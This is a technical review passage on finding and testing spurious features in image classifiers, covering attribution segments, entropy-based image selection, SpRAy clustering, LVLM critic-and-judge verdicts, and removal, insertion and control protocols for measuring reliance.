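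The result favours PPEPS-WGM, but not conclusively. Koebler and colleagues found that each method improved significantly on the original network, but they did not test the two methods against each other. If the runs are independent, the difference of 0.05 between the methods has a standard error of about 0.027. It is therefore 1.8 standard errors from zero, which falls short of the usual standard for significance.

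The comparison also covers only one dataset and one version of SAM, the ViT-B model. The tags are pale letters on a greyscale image, sometimes close to the knee. Bandages on skin are brightly coloured and have clear edges, so SAM might separate them from a lesion more reliably. A newer model prompted with the word "letter" might segment the tags in the knee images better.

This also does not test XRAI or Segment Attribution Tables, because SAM replaced the attribution instead of being combined with it. The judge saw segments of the picture without any indication of which ones the classifier relied on. That did little harm here, since the original network relied heavily on the tags. If the classifier had ignored the tags, the judge would still have labelled them spurious, and the correction would have been unnecessary. An experiment that ranked SAM's segments by attribution before the judge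 saw them would show how much of the difference is due to the borders alone.

### Choosing an approach

Evidence segments are the better starting point when nobody knows what the spurious feature might be. They need no list of names, and they can mark a patch of shading or part of an object that a segmentation model would not outline separately. They also work on images unlike those used to train segmentation models, such as scans from an unusual instrument. Their vague borders matter less at this stage because a person only has to recognise what the segment covers.

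Content segments are more useful once an engineer can name the feature. After seeing a few letter tags, the engineer can prompt a segmentation model with "letter", measure the attribution on every tag in the dataset and find out whether the classifier relies on them in 2% of the images or in half. This count is harder to get from evidence segments, because the third segment in one image doesn't correspond to the third in another.

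Content segments also make better correction masks if they fit the feature closely. A mask that follows the edge of a bandage excludes the neighbouring skin, while a Gaussian segment may include part of the mole. But the engineer should check a sample of the masks first, since a segment containing both the bandage and the mole would do more damage than a loose ellipse around the bandage.

Neither approach handles features that overlap, such as a ruler across a lesion, or features that cover the whole picture, such as a colour cast. A better test for a colour cast is to compare the classifier's accuracy on altered and unaltered images.

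For a localised feature, an engineer could also combine the two kinds of segment by keeping only the pixels of an evidence segment that lie inside the outline of the letter. This would remove the blank film that PPEPS-WGM includes. If the segmentation model has joined the letter to the bone, it would also remove most of the bone, because the evidence segment covers only the area around the tag. Koebler and colleagues did not test this combination, but their knee X-rays would suit a test of it, since they added the tags themselves and can check the result against the exact pixels.

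## Choosing images and judging which segments are spurious

An evidence segment shows where the attribution lies, but not whether the classifier should use the features there. Judging this requires subject knowledge, and even an expert may find some cases unclear. Pahde and colleagues mention the marks that dermatologists leave on skin, which have a medical meaning but no causal effect on the diagnosis. A classifier that uses these marks may be relying on a doctor's suspicion rather than on the appearance of the lesion.

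A person can supply this knowledge by looking at every segment, or by writing it down once for an LVLM to apply. Either way, each judgement takes time or money, so it helps to choose images that are likely to contain a spurious feature.

### Choosing the most confident predictions

Koebler and colleagues choose images by the entropy of the classifier's output:

H(x) = −Σₖ ŷₖ log ŷₖ

Here ŷₖ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class k. Entropy is low when one class gets nearly all the probability. With two classes and natural logarithms, it is 0.056 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.673 for 0.6 and 0.4. Koebler and colleagues keep the training images with the lowest entropy: 256 of the 1,000 knee X-rays and 1,024 of the 3,600 skin images.

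The method selects the images with the lowest prediction entropy, on the assumption that a shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, so the classifier should be more confident on images that contain it. On the knee data, 56% of the selected images had a tag, compared with 25% of a random selection and 2% of the images with the highest entropy. If the two classes are equal in size, the lowest-entropy quarter of the training data contained more than half of all the tagged knees, and selecting it required no tag labels.

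*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) gives the assumption some support. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it), and finds that a network may prefer a more available feature to a more predictive one. Low-entropy sampling works if the spurious feature is more available than the genuine one, as a printed letter probably is compared with a slightly narrowed joint.

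The ranking fails when the core feature is easy too. If the arthritic knees were all severe cases, with the bones touching, the classifier could be just as sure about those without a tag, and they might fill most of the selection. When there are two spurious features, images with the easier one can take the places of images with the other, which might then go unnoticed. Long training is another risk, because a network that has memorised its training images is almost certain about all of them, so the ranking depends on tiny differences.

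Koebler and colleagues report the share of images with the spurious feature for knees but not for bandages, so it isn't clear how well the sampling worked for bandages. A cautious user could add some random images to the selection, or take the lowest-entropy images from each class so that one easy class doesn't dominate.

### Clustering whole maps

Entropy doesn't show which images share a feature. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images whose attribution maps look alike. A person can then inspect a few images from each group instead of thousands of heatmaps.

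SpRAy first computes an attribution map for every image of a class, usually by relevance propagation, and shrinks the maps to save time. It then measures how similar each map hᵢ is to its nearest neighbours. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* gives a common choice of similarity:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The setting σ controls how quickly the similarity falls as the maps become more different. Pairs that are not near neighbours get a similarity of 0. The similarities form a matrix S, and the sums of its rows form a diagonal matrix D. SpRAy then finds the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of

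L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each map a short list of coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm groups the maps by these coordinates.

To see why this works, suppose two maps are bright in the corner and two are bright over the joint. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs, ignoring each map's similarity to itself. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83, and the large jump after the second suggests two clusters. The sign of the entries in the second eigenvector separates the corner maps from the joint maps, and the entries are equal within each pair and opposite between pairs.

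*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) also averages the heatmaps in each cluster. This makes sense for brain scans, where the same structure appears in about the same place. Position can be a problem with photographs because two maps look alike only if their bright areas overlap.

Pahde and colleagues ran into this problem in 2025, when they applied SpRAy to a ResNet-50 trained on skin images. Clustering the input maps, which have one value per pixel, revealed the microscope ring they had inserted around some melanomas, but not the rulers, which appear at different positions and angles. The images with rulers were scattered over the whole plot.

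Pahde and colleagues found the rulers by clustering latent relevance instead. Relevance propagation assigns a value to every activation as it works back to the pixels, so SpRAy can use the values from an intermediate layer. They took the values after the third of the network's four blocks and kept only the highest in each channel, regardless of position, so a ruler above the lesion and one beside it can have similar lists of values. Clustering these lists revealed both the rulers and the ring. Latent relevance also revealed the artificial brightening in chest X-rays, which no segment could outline.

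However, a common spurious feature may not look unusual. When Pahde and colleagues added static noise to half of the heart recordings in one class, the affected recordings formed a cluster that was not an outlier, so someone who inspected only the outliers would have missed it.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on handwritten digits. For each digit, they coloured about 20% of its images and then trained a separate network. The coloured and plain images separated clearly for six of the ten digits. The network for the digit 8 often classified other coloured digits as 8s, but SpRAy did not reveal the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* also found that SpRAy works poorly on complex features and very rare groups, such as the 12 or 13 arthritic knees with a tag.

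For large datasets, Anders and colleagues devised a score for how cleanly the clusters in a class separate, and used it to rank the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They then checked 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. The ranking was a good guide to which of the top 20 contained a suspicious feature, but it was little better than chance for the other 83.

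A high score doesn't show whether a feature is spurious either, so a person has to judge. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which Anders and colleagues judged spurious because a chest is not part of the garment.

SpRAy and evidence segments could work well together. An engineer could cluster the maps, segment a few images from each cluster and judge those segments, which would take far fewer verdicts than judging 256 images. However, SpRAy needs an attribution map for every image before the selection, while entropy needs only the classifier's output. Koebler and colleagues did not try this combination.

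### The critic and the judge

Koebler and colleagues divide the judging between two models, the critic and the judge. The critic, an LVLM, receives three pictures for each selected image: the original, a map with each segment in a different colour, and an overlay of this map on the original to help it locate the segments. It also receives the image's true class and a human-written description of that class. The description for arthritic knees lists signs such as narrowed joint spaces, bone spurs and increased bone density.

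The critic is prompted to reason in steps. It first identifies the parts of the original image that belong to the class, then describes what each segment covers and compares this with those parts. Finally, it states whether each segment is relevant and whether it covers a spurious feature.

The judge converts the critic's text into a machine-readable yes-or-no verdict for each segment. Its prompt includes example critiques with the verdicts that a person would give, so an expert can change how it treats borderline cases by changing the examples. GPT-4o was both critic and judge in the main experiments. The judge works from the critic's text alone, so it cannot detect when the critic has misidentified something in the image, such as mistaking a bone for a tag.

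The expert writes two short descriptions per dataset, or ten for the digits, instead of drawing a mask for every image. But an error in a description can affect every verdict for that class. The skin descriptions state that benign growths cover only a small part of the image, while malignant ones typically cover a large area. How much of the photograph a mole fills also depends on how close the camera was, which has nothing to do with cancer. This probably did little harm, because the critic only had to decide whether a segment covered the lesion. It could matter more if the critic had to judge which properties of the lesion were relevant.

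The pictures don't show how much attribution each segment holds, so a segment of clipped noise gets the same treatment as one that contains most of the evidence. Adding each segment's signed total to the prompt would be easy, though Koebler and colleagues did not test it.

Koebler and colleagues also use different rules for the two medical datasets. On the knee images, the judge keeps any segment that doesn't focus on a spurious feature, including plain bone, because they don't expect the LVLM to identify which part of a joint matters. On the skin images, it keeps only segments that focus on the lesion, so plain skin counts as irrelevant.

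### Verdict accuracy by model

On the knee images, the critic and judge performed very differently depending on the models used:

| Models | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 (an LVLM as critic and a text model as judge) | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o and, in November 2025, cost half as much per input token. Llama 4 Scout, whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as GPT-4o. If each of the roughly 143 tags overlapped one segment, the difference between 0.88 and 0.87 would be one or two segments. The two lowest scores show that the task was not trivial, even though the letter was plainly visible. Koebler and colleagues did not vary the critic and judge models independently, so it is unclear whether the critic missed the tags or the judge misinterpreted the critic's output.

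All five models have since been replaced by newer ones, and nobody appears to have repeated the knee test with models from 2026. These figures are therefore better evidence of how much the choice of model matters than of how well a current model would do.

Verdict accuracy leaves out segments that don't overlap a tag, so it can be high even when there are many false alarms. Seven segments in each of 256 images make 1,792 segments. If 143 of them overlap a tag, an accuracy of 0.87 means that the models correctly flagged about 124. If the models also flagged 5% of the other 1,649 segments, they would add about 82 false alarms. About 40% of the flagged segments would then overlap no tag, but the verdict accuracy would still be 0.87.

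The main text of Koebler and colleagues' paper instead describes checking only the flagged segments, which would count the 82 errors but not the 19 missed tags. Reporting both figures would solve the problem.

GPT-5 probably did not reach 1.00 by flagging far too much, because correction with GPT-5's verdicts improved the classifier at least as much as correction with GPT-4o's. Measuring what share of the joint the correction masks cover would be a more direct check.

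### The study with 18 participants

Koebler and colleagues also compared the verdicts with human judgement. They recruited 18 people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging, and asked them 26 questions about the knee and skin images. The participants first saw an image with its segments and selected the irrelevant ones, agreeing with the LVLM's selection in 88% of cases. They then read the critic's reasoning and considered it correct in 87% of cases. Finally, they compared attribution maps from before and after the correction, and judged the later ones closer to their expectations in 86% of cases.

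The first result is the most useful because the participants chose the segments themselves. For the second, they could see the critic's argument, and its fluency may have persuaded some of them. The third shows that the maps looked more sensible, but it doesn't show that the classifier was more accurate.

Koebler and colleagues note that the 88% agreement is in line with their verdict accuracy of 87%, but verdict accuracy concerns segments that overlap a known feature, while agreement depends on every segment that the participants could select. They do not describe the participants as doctors. The participants could presumably recognise a letter or a bandage as irrelevant, but the study provides little evidence about features that only a radiologist would question. Adebayo and colleagues' study of users who had not heard about the spurious signal is a harder test of whether people can find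 one.

### Recognising a known feature and detecting an unknown one

Koebler and colleagues present their procedure as a way to detect spurious features, but they already name the features in their prompts. In the knee prompt, they tell the critic that the letters R and L are markers, usually near the edge of the image, and that markers are spurious. In the skin prompt, they describe bandages as colourful patches that are typically larger than the lesion. For DecoyMNIST, they warn the critic about squares in the corners. The verdict accuracies therefore measure how well the models recognise a feature that someone has already identified.

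This is still useful. An engineer who knows that some X-rays have tags may not know which ones or where the tags are, and the procedure can find them without hand-drawn masks. But it hasn't shown that an LVLM can discover a problem the engineer doesn't know about.

Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, rely on similar knowledge. They use a vision-language model to map where the digit is in each image, then train a classifier to focus on that area. For DecoyMNIST, their list of background terms includes "corner", "patch" and "box", which they say help the model separate the grey square from the digit.

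The skin images provide some evidence that Koebler and colleagues' procedure can handle features the prompt doesn't mention. The judge keeps only segments that focus on the lesion, so it can also reject shadows and reflections. This approach needs a core feature that is easy to point to. It would not work for the knees, where the judge keeps anything that isn't a known marker. If a metal plate or a strip of shading also predicted the class, the judge would probably keep its segment.

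A direct test would be to delete the sentences about markers and bandages from the prompts, keep the class descriptions and run the procedure again. Another would be to add a second artefact that the prompts don't mention. Koebler and colleagues report neither test.

The closest experiment from 2026 is in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco). The system uses an image generator to change one feature of a picture at a time and records which changes affect the classifier. A vision-language model then receives the original picture, the altered one, a mask of the difference and a prompt to judge whether the relevant attribute, such as glasses, has changed. The prompt doesn't mention other attributes, but if the classifier responds to a change in the eyebrows, the model should still label that change irrelevant.

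Chen and colleagues compared seven models with human annotators. The models found judging relevance harder than labelling the altered pictures, and those that agreed most with the annotators included one with only 8 billion parameters. This suggests that a model can recognise an irrelevant feature without being given its name, at least in photographs of faces. This task may be easier than judging a segment, because the mask shows exactly what changed and the system takes a majority vote over several pictures. Chen and colleagues also consider general-purpose models unreliable for medical images, where judging relevance requires expert knowledge, and did not test them on such images.

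A program could also suggest names for the features first. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly rewrites a text prompt for an image generator, using only the classifier's output probabilities as feedback, so that the prompt drifts towards whatever the classifier responds to most strongly. For one classifier's "space bar" class, the resulting words included typing at a keyboard, and for "daisy" the classifier focused on background plants instead of the flower. An expert could review these words and add the spurious ones to the critic's prompt.

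### Segments that contain both kinds of feature

A yes-or-no verdict works badly for a segment that covers both a tag and part of the knee, since either answer is partly wrong. Koebler and colleagues tell the knee judge to keep such a segment only if it covers a large part of the relevant features. They don't specify how large, so the judge has to rely on the critic's wording. The same segment could get different verdicts depending on whether the critic wrote "part of the joint" or "much of the joint".

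The rule is based on area and ignores attribution. Suppose a segment contains a tag with a signed attribution total of 4 and a large piece of the joint with a total of 0.5. The judge would probably keep the segment because it covers much of the knee, although nearly all of its evidence comes from the tag. Measuring attribution separately inside and outside the tag would reveal this, but would require an outline of the tag.

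The skin judge has no explicit rule for mixed segments, so it has to decide whether a segment that covers half a bandage and half a mole "focuses on" the lesion. This matters most for the malignant images with bandages, because the training set contains only ten. If all ten are selected, each wrong verdict affects a tenth of the group.

One remedy would be to allow a third verdict, "mixed". A program could then fit two new Gaussians to the attribution inside a mixed segment and send the smaller segments back to the critic. If the tag and the bone still couldn't be separated after one or two rounds, the engineer could leave the segment out of the correction mask or draw its border by hand. This would add components only where they are needed, instead of in every image. Koebler and colleagues did not try this, and it would not help with features that overlap.

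## Testing whether the model relies on a flagged segment

A flagged segment contains positive attribution and covers something unrelated to the class, but the classifier may not rely on it. A classifier relies on a feature, such as a hospital tag, if adding or removing only that feature changes the output. An attribution map is only indirect evidence of reliance, because attribution can fall on features that don't affect the output.

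### Attribution without reliance

Suppose a translucent watermark covers part of an animal. Input A measures the animal plus the watermark's brightness, and input B measures the watermark's brightness alone. A network whose score is A − B cancels out the watermark. If the animal contributes 1 and the watermark 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, so the score is 1. Without the watermark, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the score is still 1.

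The output doesn't depend on the watermark, but the attributions do. With a reference of 0 for both inputs, they are +4 and −3 when the watermark is present. The signed total is 1 with or without the watermark. Clipping removes the −3 and leaves the +4, so PPEPS-WGM could place a segment on the watermark. Statisticians call input B a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the class but helps remove noise from another feature that does.

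Brightness can also raise attribution. With a dark baseline, a white letter can get a high value even if the score is not very sensitive to it, for the same reason that the black beetle described earlier got no attribution.

### Networks known to rely on a tag

Adebayo and colleagues tested how well attribution maps reveal reliance on a spurious feature by comparing networks they knew relied on one with networks they knew did not. They used X-rays of hands sorted by age group, X-rays of knees graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

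Each network was checked with a spurious score, which is the share of images that switch to the linked class when the feature is added. The score uses only images that lack the feature and that the network doesn't already assign to that class. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as faulty, and those that scored below 0.1 for every class and all three features counted as sound.

Adebayo and colleagues tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. For a faulty network and a tagged image, the ideal map would highlight only the tag. They measured how closely the real maps resembled this ideal, using a similarity index on which identical images score 1. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

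| Method | Hands: faulty | Hands: sound | Knees: faulty | Knees: sound | Dogs: faulty | Dogs: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both when the network relied on it and when the network ignored it. Networks that relied on the tag scored higher in eleven of the twelve comparisons, by between 0.01 and 0.21. The exception was dogs with plain gradients, where networks that ignored the tag scored higher. An engineer normally has only one network, and so has no second map to compare.

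For blur, the faulty networks' maps scored between 0.13 and 0.35, so they barely resembled the ideal even though the networks relied on the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network on images without the added feature, and concluded that the maps of these images don't alert an engineer to a fault. The figures alone don't establish this. For tags, the similarity was only 0.32–0.42 with three of the methods, so the maps differed considerably. However, an engineer would need a sound network to see the difference, and even then it wouldn't point to a tag.

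They advise computing the map on an image that contains the suspected feature, for the class linked to that feature. For the tagged knees, this means mapping the "healthy" score even when the knee is arthritic.

### Can people spot the faulty network?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. Some participants knew what the possible spurious features were and the others did not. They rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings:

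| Explanation shown | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Concept scores measure how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user has chosen, such as "tag". Among participants who hadn't been told about the features, the median rating was 4 with predictions alone and 3, the middle of the scale, with each type of explanation. The explanations therefore had some effect, but none led these participants to reject the faulty classifier. The median fell below 3 only among people who knew what to look for and saw the concept scores.

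The 2022 study tested neither DeepLIFT-SHAP nor segmented maps. Segmenting a map might help, because it makes the judge consider a small corner region separately. An LVLM may also be more thorough than a volunteer. However, Koebler and colleagues named the markers in their prompts, so their critic had been told what to look for, as some of the study's participants had.

### The 2026 watermark study

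In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution reflects what a network has learned about a feature or only how much the feature stands out. They made three versions of a training set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In one, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each class had it, and in the third, no image did. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

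They measured performance as the probability that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Training images | Test: watermark linked to class | Test: watermark on half of each class | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark linked to class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

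The networks in the top row had learned the shortcut, since their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. If attribution shows what a network has learned, attribution to the watermark should be much higher for these networks than for those in the middle row.

Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of relevance propagation. They took the absolute value of every attribution and divided the average in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, regardless of how the network had been trained.

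Between the networks in the top and middle rows, the link between watermark and class explained only 2–3% of the variance in the ratio, while the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61–70%. Watermark importance was highest for the networks trained without any watermarked images. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the brightness scale, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same, but Gradient SHAP and one form of relevance propagation now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did so for two of the three training sets. This would be expected if the methods multiply by the pixel's value.

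Clark (2024) had already reported in *XAI-TRIS* that popular attribution methods often do no better than edge detectors at finding the features that matter. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the 2026 study, but other experiments have had different results.

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a largely AI-written textbook, describes a small test with photographs of cats and cars. One network was trained on ordinary images, and another on images in which every car had a white 5 × 5 marker in the top left corner. On marked test images, the peak of the first network's map never fell on the marker. The peak of the second network's map fell there in 96% of images with plain gradients and 100% with Grad-CAM. The marker predicted the class perfectly in training, whereas Clark and colleagues' watermark was right 80% of the time, so training favoured reliance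 on the marker more strongly. The test also compared only two networks.

The Segment Attribution Tables described earlier also ranked a watermark low for a network trained on images without watermarks, possibly because they average the signed attributions before taking the absolute value. Clark and colleagues took absolute values pixel by pixel, so in the suppressor example their method would give the watermark a score of 7 instead of 1.

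PPEPS-WGM also clips pixel by pixel, so it may have the same weakness, although nobody has run the watermark test on it. Clark and colleagues used only one type of network and default settings for the attribution methods, but their results are still a good reason not to treat a bright segment over a tag as proof that the network relies on the tag. Koebler and colleagues have stronger evidence of this for their knee network, which recognised only 3 of the 100 arthritic knees with a tag.

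### Removing the segment

The simplest direct test is to erase the segment and run the classifier again. *Hide and Seek* defines the effect of a concept in one image as

M(x) − M(x̃)

where x is the original image, x̃ is the image with the concept hidden, and M is the predicted probability of the class. Averaging this over many images gives an overall effect. The method then divides the average by the standard deviation, which lowers the score of concepts whose effects vary erratically between images.

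Removing a segment can change the logits a lot but barely change the probability. Suppose a tag raises the "healthy" logit by 4 relative to the "arthritic" one. If removing the tag lowers the difference between the logits from 10 to 6, the probability of "healthy" falls by only 0.002. If the difference falls from 2 to −2, the probability falls by 0.76. The tag has the same effect on the logits in both cases, so an engineer should record the logits as well as the probabilities.

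Counting changed predictions gives a result that is easier to interpret. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, do this for named content segments. They edit one segment at a time and record whether the predicted class changes. For a segment name l, the count is

CoF(l) = Σₓ Σⱼ 1[name(Sₓⱼ) = l and g(iₓ, Sₓⱼ) ≠ cₓ]

Here iₓ is an image, Sₓⱼ is its j-th segment and cₓ is the class the model originally predicted. The function g gives the predicted class after the edit, and the bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

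In one test, Hinns and Martens trained a network to recognise six activities. It was 99% accurate on the training images, where all the climbers were on rock walls, but only 21% accurate on test images with different settings. They then blurred each segment of the training images in turn. For climbing, 46.2% of the blurs that changed the prediction were of rock, and the next most common were of trees, at 11.7%. They could therefore detect the network's reliance on rock without any images from new settings.

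Measuring the effect of removing a segment across all images can hide a model's reliance on a rare feature. In another test, Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse images in a set of horses and zebras. Removing the watermark changed the prediction in only 1.2% of all training images, compared with 5.3% for trees. But among images in which the segmentation model detected a watermark, removing it changed the prediction in 24.5%, the highest figure for any segment that appeared in at least 20 images.

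That figure is hard to interpret without a control, because editing a banner changed the prediction in 23.8% of cases and editing sand did so in 21.2%. Hinns and Martens also used different kinds of edits, filling in the watermarks with an image generator but blurring most other segments. Segment size matters too, because blurring half the picture is likely to change the prediction whatever the segment shows.

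### Pasting the feature into other images

The reverse test adds the feature to images that don't have it. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score works this way. For the knee data, an engineer would paste an R onto untagged images of arthritic knees that the network classifies correctly, and count how many it then classifies as healthy.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) reports insertion tests on an ImageNet classifier. In each of three scenarios, the image showed one class, and the researchers introduced a concept they expected to suggest another. The classifier recognised the true class much less often and was more likely to predict the other class, even though the image contained nothing from that class.

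Insertion can reveal reliance that removal misses. If an X-ray has two tags and either is enough for the prediction, removing one doesn't change the prediction, but pasting one onto an untagged X-ray does. Insertion also leaves most of the original image intact, so there is less to reconstruct. But a pasted object may have a sharp edge or the wrong lighting, and the network may respond to those flaws instead of the object.

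Every DecoyMNIST image already has a grey square, so the natural test is to change the square's shade. An engineer can take an image of a 3 and repaint its square in the shade used for 7s in training. If the network's prediction changes to 7, the network relies on the square.

### Unnatural edits

Covering or blurring a segment may produce an image unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's response to it may have little to do with the missing feature. A black rectangle is nearly invisible on the dark edge of an X-ray but stands out as a new object on skin. Blurring has little effect on still water, but Hinns and Martens point out that it greatly changes highly textured segments such as fur.

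*Hide and Seek* chooses among seven fills: blur, black, white, the mean colour, a shift in hue, black with noise, and noise followed by blur. For each fill, it computes the change in the image's embedding from a vision-language model, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space. It then keeps the fill whose change is closest in direction to the vector for the concept's name. This method favours fills that hide the concept well, but it doesn't measure whether the result looks natural, and it requires a name for the feature.

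Image generators can produce more convincing fills, but they may change more than the user intended. When Hinns and Martens replaced the water around rowing boats with grass, the prediction changed for 68.8% of river segments and 71.5% of sea segments. In one of their edited pictures, the generator also altered the faces of the people in the boat and wrote text across the grass. They found such distortions hard to detect automatically, but minimal when the segment was small and the generator had no text prompt. The method is therefore better suited to small segments such as tags than to backgrounds.

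Gaussian segments fit loosely, so erasing a whole one may also remove part of the joint. For a removal test, it is better to use the evidence segment to find the tag and then draw a tighter mask around the letter.

A different approach is to let the classifier determine the edit, while a second network keeps the image plausible. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers z and reconstructs the image from it. They change z in the direction that lowers the classifier's score:

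z_λ = z − λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z

Here D is the part that reconstructs the image, f is the classifier and λ is the step size. They increase λ until f's prediction has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise. They then run a classifier for another feature on the original and altered reconstructions, and divide the change in its output by the change in f's output. A ratio near 1 means the two classifiers use the same features, and a ratio near 0 means they do not.

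As a check, Cohen and colleagues biased a smiling classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier. In their example image, the ratio for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. They also found that "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions, but had a low ratio. Two features can therefore be correlated in a dataset without the classifier for one using the other.

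This method depends on what the autoencoder can reproduce. One trained on X-rays might reproduce a small letter badly, and the test could then miss a tag that the classifier relies on.

### A protocol with controls

Erasing any part of an image may change the score, so the change needs a baseline. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, show why in a related experiment. They kept only the top-ranked 10% of pixels in a training image, replaced the rest with the average colour, and took one further training step on the result. This reduced the loss on a chosen test image by 0.156 on average. Keeping a random 10% of the pixels reduced it by 0.083, so less than half of the improvement was due to the ranking.

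For a flagged segment, scattered random pixels would be a poor control because they don't form a compact shape. A control segment should have the same shape and area as the real one. A short protocol could be:

1. Choose images that were not used to find the feature. Record the logits and predicted class for each.
2. Erase the feature with at least two different fills, and record how the logits and the prediction change.
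3. In a fresh copy of each image, erase a control segment of equal area that covers neither the feature nor the core evidence. It should have similar contrast, since filling blank film with more blank film changes nothing.
4. Apply the same fills at the same position in images that lack the feature, to measure the effect of the fill itself.
5. Paste the feature into images without it, and paste an equally large piece of plain background into copies of the same images.
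6. Subtract the control result from the feature result image by image, and report the averages separately for each class.

Suppose pasting a tag onto 100 correctly classified arthritic knees changes 60 predictions to "healthy", while pasting a piece of plain film changes 3. If the prediction changes in both tests for 2 knees, the difference is 57 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47 to 67. That would be strong evidence that the network relies on the tag. If the film changed 50 predictions instead, the network would be sensitive to pasting in general and the test would show little about tags.

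It also helps to erase a piece of the joint the same size as the tag. If erasing the tag lowers the score by 4 and erasing the piece of the joint lowers it by 0.5, the engineer knows that the tag matters more than that piece of core evidence.

Another kind of control compares the tested network with other networks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks image regions for the tested network, a network trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) builds on these rankings. For each image, it measures how well the tested network's ranking matches the attribute network's, after removing whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain. If a bright letter attracts attribution in all three networks, this step should remove much of its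 effect.

The earlier method makes the comparison over a whole dataset and adds permutation tests, which estimate how often shuffled data would give an equally strong match. These comparisons still rely on attribution maps, so Achara and colleagues also mask the identified regions. Masking the regions linked to the real task substantially worsened the classifications. Training the extra networks requires labels for the suspected attribute, so the method suits a shortcut the engineer already suspects.

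### Global features

Clark and colleagues also tested lightness, a feature that covers the whole image, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In one training set, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. Networks trained on this set scored 0.97 on images with the same link between lightness and class, but only 0.64 when dark and bright images were equally common in both classes.

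Clark and colleagues represented each image by its hue, lightness and saturation, and measured how much of the total attribution went to lightness. With four of the five attribution methods, this share was larger for brighter images and smaller for darker ones whether or not the network had learned to use lightness as a shortcut, so those maps didn't reveal the shortcut. With deconvolution, an older method, the share rose for both dark and bright images, but only in the networks that had learned the shortcut.

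Editing the whole image is a more reliable test. Hinns and Martens coloured the black background of each MNIST image according to its digit, then changed it to the next digit's colour. The prediction changed for every image. A heatmap might have highlighted the background, but it could not have shown that the prediction depended on the colour. An engineer who suspects blur or a tint can blur or tint images from every class and check whether the predictions move towards one class.

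Features linked to a patient's sex or ethnicity can be just as hard to locate. Achara and colleagues note that these features may be diffuse or appear in different places in different images. For such features, a difference in accuracy between patient groups is often the clearest sign of a problem.

### Overlapping features

If a ruler lies across a mole, removing the ruler from the image means redrawing the part of the mole underneath. A change in the classifier's score could then come from the missing ruler or from the redrawn mole.

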